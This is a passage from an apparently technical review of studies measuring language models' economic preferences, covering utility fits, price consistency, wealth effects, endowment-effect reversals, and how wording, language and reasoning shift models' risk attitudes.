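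This supports the ranking better than the distances. A fixed bias toward the letter A would produce the same answers about the car, since it would decide only the close cases, and averaging would improve the predictions by cancelling it. Either way, a pair on which the model always answers A enters the data as a 50–50 split. If the model is otherwise mostly consistent, much of the noise that sets the scale is therefore position bias. The answers about the car show only that its dollar value is between $1,000 and $10,000, and GPT-4o might answer A across much of that range.

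Another objection is that the model may be comparing two pieces of news, because the prompt presents each option as an observation about the world. News that 1,000 people in a country survived a terminal illness is good, but it also implies that 1,000 people there were terminally ill. How bad that is depends on what the model believed beforehand. The model could therefore prefer one piece of news to another without valuing one group's lives less.

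Mazeika and colleagues intended the outcomes to be understood against an assumed background, which the NeurIPS version lists as a limitation. They write that a model that believes cancer has already been cured might assign a low utility to news of a cure, but that they found little distortion in practice. However, when a reader reran their released code with options that spelled out who would die as well as who would be saved, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini showed much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions. Mazeika and colleagues have also said that exchange rates move much closer to one to one when models reason before answering. For side payments, what matters is how much an agent would give to bring an outcome about, which can be quite different from how much it values hearing about it.

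The utilities are also specific to the model's default persona. When Llama 3.3 70B played American politicians, its utilities as Bernie Sanders had a correlation of 0.98 with its utilities as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, but only 0.13 with its utilities as Donald Trump. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* fitted separate utilities over 6,000 tasks for the ordinary assistant and six personas, including a slacker, a contrarian and a mathematician. No two sets of utilities had a correlation stronger than 0.51, though the study had excluded personas that were too similar.

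Mazeika and colleagues accept that personas change the utilities but argue that the default ones are stable. For GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, the utilities stayed highly correlated across seven languages, several phrasings and labels, and long stretches of unrelated software work. But the list of outcomes runs from coffee mugs to asteroids, so the correlations mostly reflect large differences in utility and can miss the small ones that exchange rates depend on. If a is 0.1, a shift of 0.23 in the utility of one group relative to another changes their exchange rate tenfold.

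### Improving one of the options

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue that fitting a utility function to a fixed list of choices is too easy a test. If a model prefers A to B, it should also prefer an improved version of A to B. They took 100 outcomes from the original list and had Claude Opus 4.6 write three worse and three better versions of each, giving each outcome a ladder of seven tiers. GPT-5.5 then checked that the tiers were in a sensible order. One ladder runs from a person feeling "a faint flicker of contentment" for ten minutes, through being happy for ten minutes, to feeling happiness more intense than any they have ever felt.

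The models compared each tier with 30 fixed outcomes, 20 times each. This gives every model 3,000 curves, each showing how often the seven tiers of a ladder beat one fixed outcome. Ajayi and colleagues counted the curves that never fall as the tier improves:

| Curves that never fall | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 Hybrid | 79.5% | 70.7% |
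| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |

The average over the 16 model configurations was 59.5%. When the same models compared two tiers of one ladder directly, they picked the better one 97.3% of the time, so they could rank the tiers correctly. Yet when the alternative was saving an alligator, GLM-4.5 Hybrid was less likely to choose a person being happy than the same person being mildly happy.

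Coherence didn't clearly rise with capability. GPT-5.4 scored lower than GPT-5.4 Mini with or without reasoning, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 60.0%. Reasoning greatly raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models but lowered the score of GLM-4.5 Hybrid.

A curve fails if a tier wins 9 times out of 20 after the tier below it won 10 times, so these figures don't mean that 40% of the models' preferences are cycles. If the win rate drops from 90% at one tier to 80% at the next, both tiers still beat the fixed outcome, and no cycle exists. A Thurstonian model allows such drops when outcomes have different variances. Suppose the fixed outcome has a mean of 0, tier 4 a mean of 1 and tier 5 a mean of 2, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. Tier 5 beats tier 4 in 60% of comparisons, but it beats the fixed outcome in only 69%, while tier 4 beats the fixed outcome in 92%.

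The measure is also too lenient, because a flat curve passes. A model gets full marks if it rejects all seven tiers in favour of the fixed outcome, or if it always answers A. Opus 4.6 had the highest score, but its average win rate hardly changed from tier 1 to tier 7. With reasoning on, only 58% of its curves showed a statistically significant upward trend, the lowest share of any configuration. GPT-5.4 Nano without reasoning had the lowest score of the chat models, but 86% of its curves showed a significant upward trend. The test therefore gives good reason to doubt that the models' values are as coherent as Mazeika and colleagues concluded, but its ranking of models is hard to interpret.

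Ajayi and colleagues also excluded all 17 dollar outcomes because they wanted to vary the quality of an outcome and not just a number. The study therefore lacks a simple test needed for setting prices, which is whether a model chooses larger sums over the same fixed outcome at least as often as it chooses smaller ones.

### One noisy ranking or several

A language model's inconsistent answers could be random variation around a single ranking, as in a Thurstonian model, or the language model could be switching between rankings. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this on seven open models. The models compared 50 items in each of four sets: jokes, people to sacrifice in a car accident, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

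Chawla and colleagues test a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If x beats y at least half the time and y beats z at least half the time, then x should beat z at a rate no lower than the higher of those two. In nearly all cases, the models broke this rule more than random slips around one ranking could explain. The violations persisted when Chawla and colleagues used only answers to one wording with the options in one order.

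Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single noisy ranking fits, and they reject the Thurstonian model of Mazeika and colleagues, among others. That conclusion is slightly too strong. The condition holds when every outcome has the same amount of noise, but Mazeika and colleagues give each outcome its own variance, and the example with tiers 4 and 5 breaks the condition without a second ranking. Outright cycles are stronger evidence against the model, because no set of Thurstonian means can produce them. GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman over the athlete.

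As an alternative, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture in which the model picks one of several rankings at random and answers from it, with some noise. The mixture often predicted new answers better. For the car accidents, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B. But the method also found 4.9 rankings in OLMo 3 7B's answers about which city has more people. Each city has only one population, so those rankings can't be competing values. They may come from gaps in the model's knowledge or from different shortcuts, and some of the rankings in the moral questions could have similar causes.

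If a model switches between rankings, its average utilities can be a poor basis for payments. Suppose the minimum payment it accepts for an outcome is $20 in half of its conversations and $80 in the other half. A fitted scale might put the price at $50, but the model would reject that offer half the time and be overpaid by $30 the other half.

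## Dollar valuations as a direct test of quasilinearity

The most obvious way to learn an outcome's dollar value to a model is to ask the model. An agent with quasilinear preferences has one dollar value for each outcome, and every price it names must follow from those values. A single answer can't show whether this holds, but several answers can contradict each other.

In July 2026, Ford and colleagues tested whether any such set of values could reproduce six models' prices. They gave each model a few sentences describing a person and what they wanted, such as a traveller whose main priority was a low fare, and asked it to price flights, apartments or hotel rooms for that person. The prices are therefore the model's estimates of what each option is worth to the person described.

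### Two ways to ask for the same price

An item query describes one item without a listed price, and the answer is the most the user would pay for it. An offer-pair query describes two items with their listed prices, and the answer is how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between the two offers. This answer is positive if the second offer is the better deal and negative if it is the worse one.

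If the first item is worth v(x) and costs p, and the second is worth v(y) and costs q, the answer r to the offer-pair query has to satisfy

v(y) − (q + r) = v(x) − p, so r = [v(y) − q] − [v(x) − p]

Suppose a model outputs $400 and $500 as the most the user would pay for two flights, which are priced at $220 and $360. The first flight leaves the user $180 better off and the second $140, so the second would have to be $40 cheaper to match the first. If the model outputs −$75 for the offer-pair query, it is off by $35, which is 12% of the average listed price. The cross-format check compares the two types of query in this way.

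The other check uses only offer-pair queries. If the model's valuation is $20 for switching from the first flight to a third and −$70 for switching from the third to the second, then its valuation for switching directly from the first to the second should be −$50. An answer of −$75 would miss by $25. Ford and colleagues call the route through an intermediate offer a path.

They also fit all the answers at once. For each description of a user, a program looks for the item values that come closest to reproducing the model's average answers to both types of query. Every item gets its own value, with no assumption about how much an hour of travel time or an extra bedroom is worth. The misfit is the typical distance between the average answers and the answers that the best values imply:

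T = √[(1/Q) × Σ (average answer − implied answer)²]

where Q is the number of queries. Random variation alone would make T larger than zero, so Ford and colleagues simulated 2,000 data sets for each group of queries in which the fitted values were exactly right and only the model's usual variation remained. They reject self-consistency if the real misfit is larger than nearly all of the simulated ones.

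Three kinds of item, each with three descriptions of a user, made nine groups. Each model answered each of 300 queries 15 times, always in a new conversation, for 4,500 calls per model.

### How far the prices disagree

| | Groups that reject | Misfit, flights | Misfit, apartments | Misfit, hotels | Path checks failed | Cross-format checks failed | Preferred offer reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
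| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 9 | 4.6% | 1.6% | 19.9% | 68.8% | 85.4% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 9 of 9 | 2.1% | 2.0% | 18.9% | 53.1% | 77.1% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 9 of 9 | 4.0% | 2.2% | 19.2% | 38.5% | 83.3% | 2.1% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9 of 9 | 3.0% | 3.2% | 23.2% | 39.6% | 64.6% | 4.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 9 of 9 | 4.9% | 6.1% | 36.0% | 55.2% | 87.5% | 10.4% |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 4 of 9 | 5.0% | 2.8% | 44.9% | 6.2% | 41.7% | 2.1% |

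The misfit columns are percentages of the average listed price. A check fails when the disagreement is too large to be random variation, even if it is only a few dollars.

Qwen's misfit is larger than that of Claude Opus 4.8 in all three domains, so its four rejections don't show that it is the most consistent model. Qwen's answers vary more from one call to the next, which makes a misfit of a given size harder to detect. For renters who care most about low rent, Qwen's $67 misfit could easily have come from chance, while the $28 misfit of Opus 4.8 could not.

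For flights, the misfit is $8 to $18 on an average price of around $370, which would do little harm to most side payments. The hotel misfit is much worse, at $104 to $247 a night. Some of the gap comes from the design, which includes only three hotel rooms. The hotel fit therefore has three values for 23 queries, while the flight fit has 19 values for 38 queries and can absorb more of the disagreement. If the errors were spread evenly over the queries, this difference would make the hotel misfit about 1.3 times as large as the flight misfit, but it is four to nine times as large. The hotel offers are also extreme, ranging from half a star to five stars and from $100 to $1,000 a night, so the models had to name much larger adjustments.

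The last column counts the pairs in which the two types of query clearly favour different offers. For these pairs, an agent that subtracted each listed price from the user's maximum would book one offer, and an agent that compared the offers directly would book the other. Opus 4.8 had 5 such pairs among its 18 flight comparisons, despite its small average misfit, because a small error can change the choice between two similar deals. The hotel comparisons had only one such pair across all six models.

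Ford and colleagues also divided four simple changes, such as a longer flight or a larger apartment, into smaller and smaller steps. With two steps, the sum of a model's valuations differed from its direct valuation of the whole change by 0.5% to 8.3% of the price, depending on the model. With sixteen steps, the difference was 10.5% to 36.2%. Four changes are too few to generalize from, but the results suggest that a model could agree to a very different total price if the other side negotiated an upgrade in small steps.

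### Whether wealth effects could explain the misfit

The test assumes that preferences are quasilinear, so an orderly agent with wealth effects would fail it too. Ford and colleagues list this as a limitation, and their data can't show whether a failure comes from wealth effects or from disorderly preferences. But we can estimate the likely size of a wealth effect.

Suppose a traveller has logarithmic utility for money and $5,000 to spend, and would pay $400 for the first flight in the example and $500 for the second. The traveller's truthful answer to the offer-pair query is −$36 instead of −$40, a discrepancy of about 1% of the average price. With only $1,000 to spend, the answer would be −$10, a substantial discrepancy, but none of the descriptions suggests a traveller who is nearly out of money. Even for two hotel rooms that cost $100 and $1,000, and are worth $60 and $400 to a guest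 with $5,000, the wealth effect changes the answer by only about $3. An average misfit of more than $100 would require a very poor guest or a much steeper curve.

It seems more likely that the prices the models give depend on how the question is asked. In an offer-pair query, the model can use the listed prices to judge what such rooms usually cost, but in an item query it has to guess. The descriptions are also vague. One traveller would pay "somewhat more" for a shorter flight, and a model that answers every query in a new conversation may imagine a different budget each time. Ford and colleagues don't identify the cause. They also didn't put the same queries to people, who contradict themselves about prices too, so we don't know whether the models are any less consistent than the users they stand in for.

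### Buying and selling the same mug

Quasilinearity also makes a prediction about ownership. Let v₁ be the value of having an item, v₀ the value of not having it, and w the agent's wealth. A buyer's willingness to pay (WTP) and an owner's willingness to accept (WTA) are the prices at which each is indifferent:

v₁ + (w − WTP) = v₀ + w

v₀ + (w + WTA) = v₁ + w

Wealth cancels in both equations, so both prices equal v₁ − v₀. Risk aversion of the form f(v(x) + m) can't create a gap between them either.

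A wealth effect can make an owner's selling price (WTA) differ from a buyer's price, but normally only by making the selling price higher. An owner with wealth w who sells at WTA ends up with w + WTA and no item. A buyer who starts in that position and pays WTA ends up where the owner began, with w and the item. The owner's selling price at wealth w is therefore the buyer's price at wealth w + WTA. If people pay more for a good as they get richer, the selling price must be higher than the buyer's price at wealth w. For a cheap item the difference should be tiny, because a few dollars hardly change anyone's wealth.

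People typically ask far more to give up an object than they would pay for it, which psychologists call the endowment effect. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) found the opposite in four small open models: Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 and Olmo3-7B. Each model was asked for the lowest price at which it would sell an item it had just received, and the highest price it would pay for the item if it didn't own it. The items were everyday objects such as a mug, a notebook and a travel umbrella. The prompts described no user, so these are the models' default preferences.

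All four models asked less as sellers than they offered as buyers. Qwen3-4B, with reasoning turned on, would sell the mug for $5.17 on average and buy it for $7.89. Someone could therefore make $2.72 each time they bought the mug from this model and sold it back. A wealth effect could explain this only if the model wants mugs less as it gets richer, and even then a $5 change in wealth would have to lower its price by a third.

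Tak and colleagues suspected that the model treated selling as getting rid of something unwanted. They tried one prompt in which the owner wants to get rid of the item, and another in which the item was a gift and someone asks to buy it. Qwen3-4B's selling price was $3.84 with the first prompt and $4.13 with the second. The difference is in the expected direction, but both prices are below the original $5.17, so the suspected cause explains little of the gap.

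They suggest that training models to be helpful may have taught them to charge a fair price instead of holding out for a higher one. Another possibility is that the model estimates a mug's retail price, then answers slightly below it when asked for a minimum and slightly above it when asked for a maximum. In that case, neither number measures how much the model values the mug.

The reversal may not extend to larger models. In an older study, *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) asked 20 models for buying and selling values of the same asset in various management scenarios. On a scale from −1 to 1, where a positive score is the human pattern, GPT-4o scored 0.06, close to no gap. But the models had to choose from eleven percentages instead of naming a price, so the two studies are hard to compare.

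### Prices inferred from choices of hotel room

Researchers can estimate a price from a model's choices without asking the model to name one. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) had models choose between 240 pairs of rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms differed in their view, floor, extras and cancellation terms, and cost between HK$1,600 and HK$3,200 a night. The prompt gave the model the role of an assistant that makes all of a user's decisions, but the basic version included no information about the user.

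They fitted a random utility model in which each feature adds a fixed amount to a room's utility and each dollar of price subtracts a fixed amount. If access to the hotel's club adds 1.6 and each Hong Kong dollar subtracts 0.002, club access is worth 1.6/0.002, or HK$800. This method has an advantage over reading values from the odds alone, because making every choice more decisive would multiply both numbers by the same factor and leave the dollar value unchanged.

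The table shows the estimates in Hong Kong dollars. In each pair of numbers, the first comes from the original order of the two rooms, and the second comes from the same room pairs with the order swapped. The last column shows the estimates from an earlier study of people, which used the same room features.

| Extra paid per night for… | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
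| Harbour view | 511 / 193 | 116 / 365 | 264 / 241 | 771 |
| Club access | 1,874 / 1,529 | 1,349 / 1,473 | 849 / 725 | 437 |
| Free cancellation | 1,616 / 1,234 | 712 / 747 | 439 / 403 | 122 |
| Wine and beer in the minibar | 325 / 517 | 304 / 211 | 165 / 157 | 226 |
| Guest smartphone | 1,287 / 1,259 | 377 / 378 | 128 / 190 | 164 |

Gemini's prices barely change with the order, while GPT-4o's price for a harbour view triples. Some of that increase is statistical uncertainty, since the view had no significant effect on GPT-4o's choices in the first run. All three models' prices are lower than people's for the view and much higher for club access and free cancellation.

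Reusens and colleagues then reworded the prompt in three ways without changing its content. Gemini's prices again stayed close together, GPT-4o's spread further, and Llama's spread so widely that some of its prices for the view, the club and the smartphone became negative. Changing the amount of detail about a feature had a large effect on every model. Removing the original prompt's mention of the club's breakfast and evening cocktails roughly halved the price of club access, which could be sensible because breakfast has value. Adding a sentence about famous people's boats and beautiful sunsets nearly doubled the price of a harbour view for Gemini and more than quadrupled it for the other two, which is harder to defend.

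These prices can't test quasilinearity because the fitting formula assumes it. In the formula, a feature has the same dollar value in a cheap room as in an expensive one, and the user's wealth doesn't appear. The formula describes Gemini's choices very well, with a fit of 0.92 on a scale where 0 means that the room's features explain nothing. The fit is 0.80 for GPT-4o and 0.63 for Llama. So over this range of prices, a fixed dollar value for each feature is at least a good approximation to how Gemini chooses.

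The approximation broke down when the prompt described a business traveller whose company pays for everything. Gemini's estimated price for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, nearly thirty times the cost of the most expensive room. The estimate is this high because the price of a room hardly affected the choice, so the calculation divided by a number close to zero. It doesn't mean that the model would pay that much. After Reusens and colleagues added three examples in which the traveller had picked the more expensive room, Gemini began to prefer higher prices, so no sum of money could compensate for a worse room. When the prompt described a student on a tight budget, Gemini took the cheaper room every time.

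Four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, produced no usable prices. Their choices mostly followed the order of the options or implied that they preferred paying more. *PriceBench* (2026) applies the same general approach to bookings by 28 models acting on their own defaults. It also estimates the shape of their response to price instead of assuming it is linear.

### How prices change with income

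The direct test for a wealth effect is to change how much money somebody has and ask them to price the same good again. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) does this with a survey that economists had already used to measure what cleaner rivers and lakes are worth to American households. The model advises a household of four on whether to vote for a policy that improves water quality but costs them a fixed tax every year for five years. The tax ranges from $20 to $3,000, and the household's income is $35,000, $75,000 or $200,000. The estimated price is the lowest tax at which fewer than half of the model's votes are yes.

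If the advice followed quasilinear preferences, income would not affect the price. In 69 comparisons across six models, the price never fell when income rose. Many of these comparisons are weak evidence, because at an income of $200,000 the models often still voted yes at the highest tax offered. But Alexander and Kling could estimate the income elasticity (the percentage increase in price for 1% more income) for the two newest models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. It was between 1.0 and 2.2 for incomes between $35,000 and $75,000.

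Quasilinear preferences have an elasticity of zero, and in surveys of people it is usually well below one. An elasticity of 1 is what the logarithmic agent would show. More generally, suppose the agent's utility is v plus a CRRA function of its wealth w. A small payment p then costs it about p × w^(−γ) in utility, so the most it will pay is

p ≈ v × w^γ

and the elasticity is γ. If income can stand in for wealth, the two models advise these households as if γ were between 1 and 2.2.

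That doesn't contradict Sonnet 5's nearly risk-neutral choices between gambles over tokens, since curvature over total wealth barely affects choices at such small stakes.

Quasilinearity is a good approximation for the effect of a small side payment. A payment of $750 to a household with an income of $75,000 is 1% of that income, and would change the household's later prices by about 2% at most. Income differences between households have a much larger effect. With an elasticity of 1, a household with $75,000 would pay 2.1 times as much for the same water as one with $35,000, and with an elasticity of 2.2 it would pay 5.3 times as much. A mechanism that adds up such prices would therefore mostly give richer households what they want.

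The exact figures are uncertain. For the river and lake areas near and far from the home, the survey runs at the two lower incomes took place a week apart. The two newest models, Sonnet 5 and Terra, ran under names that their developers can redirect to an updated version, so either model may have changed between those runs. Sonnet 5 also valued cleaner water at about four times the human estimates, and Terra at about six times.

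The older models had a more basic problem. Claude Haiku 4.5 voted yes in all 600 of its first votes, even when a household with $75,000 would pay $3,000 a year. When Alexander and Kling asked it for the highest acceptable tax for a household with $100,000, its typical answers were between $575 and $1,650. Its votes and stated prices therefore disagree, as did the formats that Ford and colleagues compared. The yes votes could come from a bias towards agreeing, or towards the last option, since the prompt always listed No first.

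Other studies also find that income raises the prices that models name for people, but the size of the effect varies. Brand, Israeli and Ngwe (2024) found that income affected demand when GPT played customers in a shop. In *Valuing Time in Silicon* (2025), the amount that a language model would pay to shorten a journey rose with the traveller's income, but less than it does for people. In the water survey, the response to income was stronger than people's.

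In *Seeing Like a Shopper* (2026), models chose products from pictures of shop shelves, and whether they responded to price depended on whether the prompt described a shopper on a budget. With that description, the price responses of Qwen3.8-Flash and Claude Haiku 5.5 were close to the average for real brands. But when a shelf held the same product at two prices, one more than 50% higher than the other, Qwen picked the cheaper copy only 59% of the time. It may have misread some of the price tags, but if that doesn't explain the result, Qwen fails the simplest condition for side payments, which is that the agent prefers to keep more money.

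All of this evidence concerns the wealth of a person that the model advises or imitates. A faithful agent's valuations should depend somewhat on that person's income, because real people aren't quasilinear. No published experiment appears to have given a model money of its own, varied the amount, and asked it to price the same good each time. Such an experiment would be easy to run, because the buying and selling questions about the mug would only need an extra sentence saying that the model has $20, or $20,000, in its account.

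## How far the estimates move with wording, language and reasoning

Adding a sentence about a model's bank balance would change the question's wording as well as the model's wealth, and wording alone can change a model's answers. Researchers can't attribute a change in price to wealth until they know how large the effect of wording is. The most useful experiments on this keep the economic problem the same and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the order of the options or the language of the prompt.

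### What averaging can remove

Language models' answers to the same economic question vary for three reasons. A model gives different answers to an identical prompt because it picks its words partly at random. Changing how the question is presented shifts the answers in a particular direction. Different models, and different versions of the same model, also have different tendencies.

Suppose a model names its certainty equivalent for a gamble that pays $50 on average. Its answers to any one wording vary with a standard deviation of $5, and its average answers to different wordings vary with a standard deviation of $4. A researcher who uses K wordings, with n calls for each, gets an average with a standard error of

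√(4²/K + 5²/(K × n))

With one wording and 100 calls, the standard error is $4.03. Repeating the call averages out almost all the random variation but does not reduce the effect of the wording. Spreading the 100 calls over 20 wordings, with five calls for each, reduces the standard error to $1.02.

That average is useful only if the 20 wordings resemble those the model will be given in practice. Averaging also doesn't make the model's individual answers more consistent. An agent at work usually answers one wording once, so its price will typically be √(4² + 5²), or about $6.40, away from the average. Averaging can't remove differences between models, because the average of two models' risk attitudes describes neither model.

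Experimenters can reduce random variation in a model's answers by setting the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. According to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), repeated answers are then almost identical. But *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) warns that researchers still have to repeat the test, because arithmetic rounding can change an answer and developers sometimes update a model without announcing it.

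### Rewording a gamble for current models

Mikaelson and colleagues measured random variation and the effects of presentation in four frontier models. The models chose between even odds of 20 tokens or nothing and a sure amount of 5 to 15 tokens. The researchers rewrote the prompt in 37 ways without changing its information, for example by replacing "50%" with "5 in 10 times". Another 31 versions added a sentence that shouldn't affect a genuine preference, such as a statement that a financial adviser would review the answer. The researchers also varied the order of the options, the answer format, and whether the model saw all eleven sure amounts in one prompt.

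The first row below is a standard deviation, and the other rows show the largest difference between certainty equivalents. All values are in tokens. The figures for rewording and added sentences leave out the most extreme fifth of the versions.

| | Claude Opus 5 | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | 0.312 | 0.002 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Rewording | 0.860 | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
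| Added sentence | 0.907 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Order of options | 0.950 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Amounts together or separately | 1.459 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer format | 0.431 | 0 | 0.185 | 0.022 |

Opus 5 is the least stable of the four by Mikaelson and colleagues' measure, which is a spread, so higher numbers mean less stability. They write that it is the most stable.

Opus 5's certainty equivalent shifts by amounts that are large compared with the differences between models. The nine models that chose tokens for themselves differed by at most 1.34 tokens, and Opus 5 moves by more than that when it sees the sure amounts together instead of separately. Changing the order of the options moves its certainty equivalent by 0.95 tokens, more than twice the 0.4 tokens that separated it from risk neutrality. If the values for the two orders lie equally far above and below its earlier certainty equivalent of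 9.10, Opus 5 is cautious in one order, at about 8.6, and neutral in the other, at about 9.6.

The estimates for the other three models hardly change because these models calculate the average payoff, which doesn't depend on the wording, and choose by it. Mikaelson and colleagues give the same explanation for the growing stability of newer models. This stability may not extend to prices for goods, since a model can't calculate a price for a harbour view by multiplying probabilities and payoffs.

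### Reasoning models and conversational models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, looked for the source of this difference between models. They tested seven proprietary models, seven open ones and six intermediate versions saved while the open Olmo 3 models were in training. Each model chose between three pairs of gambles:

| Option A | Option B | Average payoffs |
|---|---|---|
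| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33.00 and 32.64 |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared with losses in place of gains. Some prompts stated the amounts and probabilities, while others listed 20 or 100 past payoffs for each option. Depending on the prompt, the model had to answer with a letter alone, a letter and one sentence of explanation, or a letter and a brief mathematical explanation. These variations, with the options shown in both orders, made 324 questions. Ge and colleagues asked every model each question ten times and also gave the same pairs to 360 people in the United States.

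The models fell into two groups. Three proprietary models that reason before answering (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with an agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The conversational models (GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) had correlations below 0.5 with the same agent. Correlations between models were above 0.8 within each group and usually about 0.6 or lower across the groups, so the type of model mattered more than its developer.

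The order of the options, the switch from gains to losses and a request for an explanation hardly changed the reasoning models' choices but strongly affected those of the conversational models. People were much closer to the reasoning models in their sensitivity to order and losses, but neither group of models chose much like people overall. The closest match to people was Claude Haiku 4.5, with a correlation of 0.42.

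When histories of outcomes replaced the stated probabilities, all seven proprietary models chose the option with the higher average payoff less often. The shift was small for GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro and very large for the conversational models. People chose that option slightly more often. Some of the models' shift may come from arithmetic errors, because a conversational model that answers with a single letter has to average up to 200 numbers without writing anything down.

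Most conversational models followed average payoffs more closely when they had to explain their choice in one sentence, but asking for a mathematical explanation often undid some of the improvement. Ge and colleagues didn't control whether a model chose first or explained first, so some explanations may only have justified a choice the model had already made.

Comparisons between related open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the split. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct behaves like a conversational model, whereas its mathematical counterpart behaves like a reasoning model. In the Olmo 3 family, the difference was already present after the first stage of fine-tuning, and later stages changed it little. Asking a model to reason aloud has a different effect from this training. It increased position bias in the small open models that Buchanan and Foster tested.

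### One set of choices, very different curves

Ge and colleagues also fitted utility curves to the choices, and two formulas with the same average error gave very different estimates. One allows different amounts of noise for gains and losses and, in CRRA terms, gives the human sample a γ of 0.13 for gambles with stated probabilities. The other, which is more common and puts a separate weight on losses, gives 0.96 for the same choices. With the fitted probability weights included, the first formula implies that these people value an even chance of $100 or nothing at about $43, while the second implies that they value it at almost nothing.

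For GPT-5.1, the best estimate of γ under the first formula is 0.13, which means mild risk aversion, but the reported 95% confidence interval runs from −0.35 to −0.28, which means risk-seeking. GPT-5.1 nearly always chose the gamble with the higher average payoff, and with only three pairs of gambles, curves that bend in either direction can fit those choices. Ge and colleagues advise caution in interpreting the fitted values.

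Even when the formula is held fixed, presentation can affect the estimates more than the choice of model does. When the prompts stated the probabilities, γ ranged from 0.07 to 0.21 across the seven proprietary models. When the prompts gave histories instead, GPT-4.1's γ fell from 0.21 to −0.53, a change about five times as large as that range.

### The same respondents in English and Chinese

The language of the prompt matters too, at least for two OpenAI models that newer ones have since replaced. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* used surveys in which real people had chosen between lotteries. GPT-4o and o1-mini received each respondent's age, gender, education, income and city, and answered as that person. The estimates of γ therefore describe personas and not the models' default preferences:

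| | People | GPT-4o, English | GPT-4o, Chinese | o1-mini, English | o1-mini, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney (64 people) | 0.420 | 1.387 | – | 0.641 | – |
| Hong Kong (997) | 0.765 | 1.620 | 1.654 | 0.509 | 0.390 |
| Dhaka (101) | 0.310 | 0.825 | – | 0.802 | – |
| Nanjing (145) | 0.130 | 0.357 | 0.951 | 0.229 | 0.250 |

According to the study's abstract, both models were more risk-averse than people, but o1-mini was less risk-averse than the real respondents in Hong Kong. Some of the models' caution elsewhere may have come from the prompt's instruction to weigh expected income against potential risks.

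Translating the prompt into Chinese had its largest effect on GPT-4o's imitation of the Nanjing respondents, where it changed γ by 0.59. One of their lotteries offered even odds of 3.85 or 0.10, an average of about 1.98. This lottery is worth 1.51 for certain at a γ of 0.357, but only 0.67 at a γ of 0.951. Replacing GPT-4o with o1-mini in English changed γ by 0.13 for the same respondents. In Hong Kong, however, changing the model moved γ by 1.11, while translating GPT-4o's prompt moved it by 0.03. A researcher therefore can't assume that either language or the choice of model matters more.

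All four estimates in Chinese are further from the human figures than those in English, although many of the original respondents answered in Chinese. Random variation is unlikely to explain the large shift for Nanjing, because the researchers ran every question three times and used the majority answer.

### Consistent in each format, different between formats

Wang and colleagues also had the four models from their budget tests play five roles in four economic games. One game measures risk attitude with 100 boxes, one of which hides a bomb. The player earns money for each box it opens but loses everything if one of them contains the bomb. A player that opens k boxes avoids the bomb with probability (100 − k)/100, so a risk-neutral player opens 50. DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-7B mostly opened 50, while GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B were more cautious than people.

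Replacing free answers with 21 listed options significantly changed 11 of the 20 average decisions (one for each model in each role). Personas changed 36% of the average decisions, and occupations had more influence than traits such as age and gender. Listed options had barely affected the consistency of GPT-4o and DeepSeek in the budget tests, so those two models could pass a test for having a utility function in both formats but have a different function in each.

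The percentages count statistically significant changes, which needn't be large. In one game, GPT-4o offered a stranger $50 out of $100 in all 100 runs, and when a model varies so little, even a small shift is statistically significant.

Qwen was much less consistent when given all 25 risk tasks in one prompt. Its consistency score fell to 0.739, a drop about five times the largest gap between the four models in the original set-up.

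### A famous game with its rules changed

Reasonable answers to a well-known problem can also be misleading. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models what they would pay to play the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a coin until it lands heads, and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third and so on. The chance that the first heads comes on toss n is 1/2^n and the prize is 2^n dollars, so every possible toss adds $1 to the average payoff, which is infinite. People nevertheless offer only small sums, and so did the models, with a median bid of $10 at temperature 0.7 and $20 at temperature 0.

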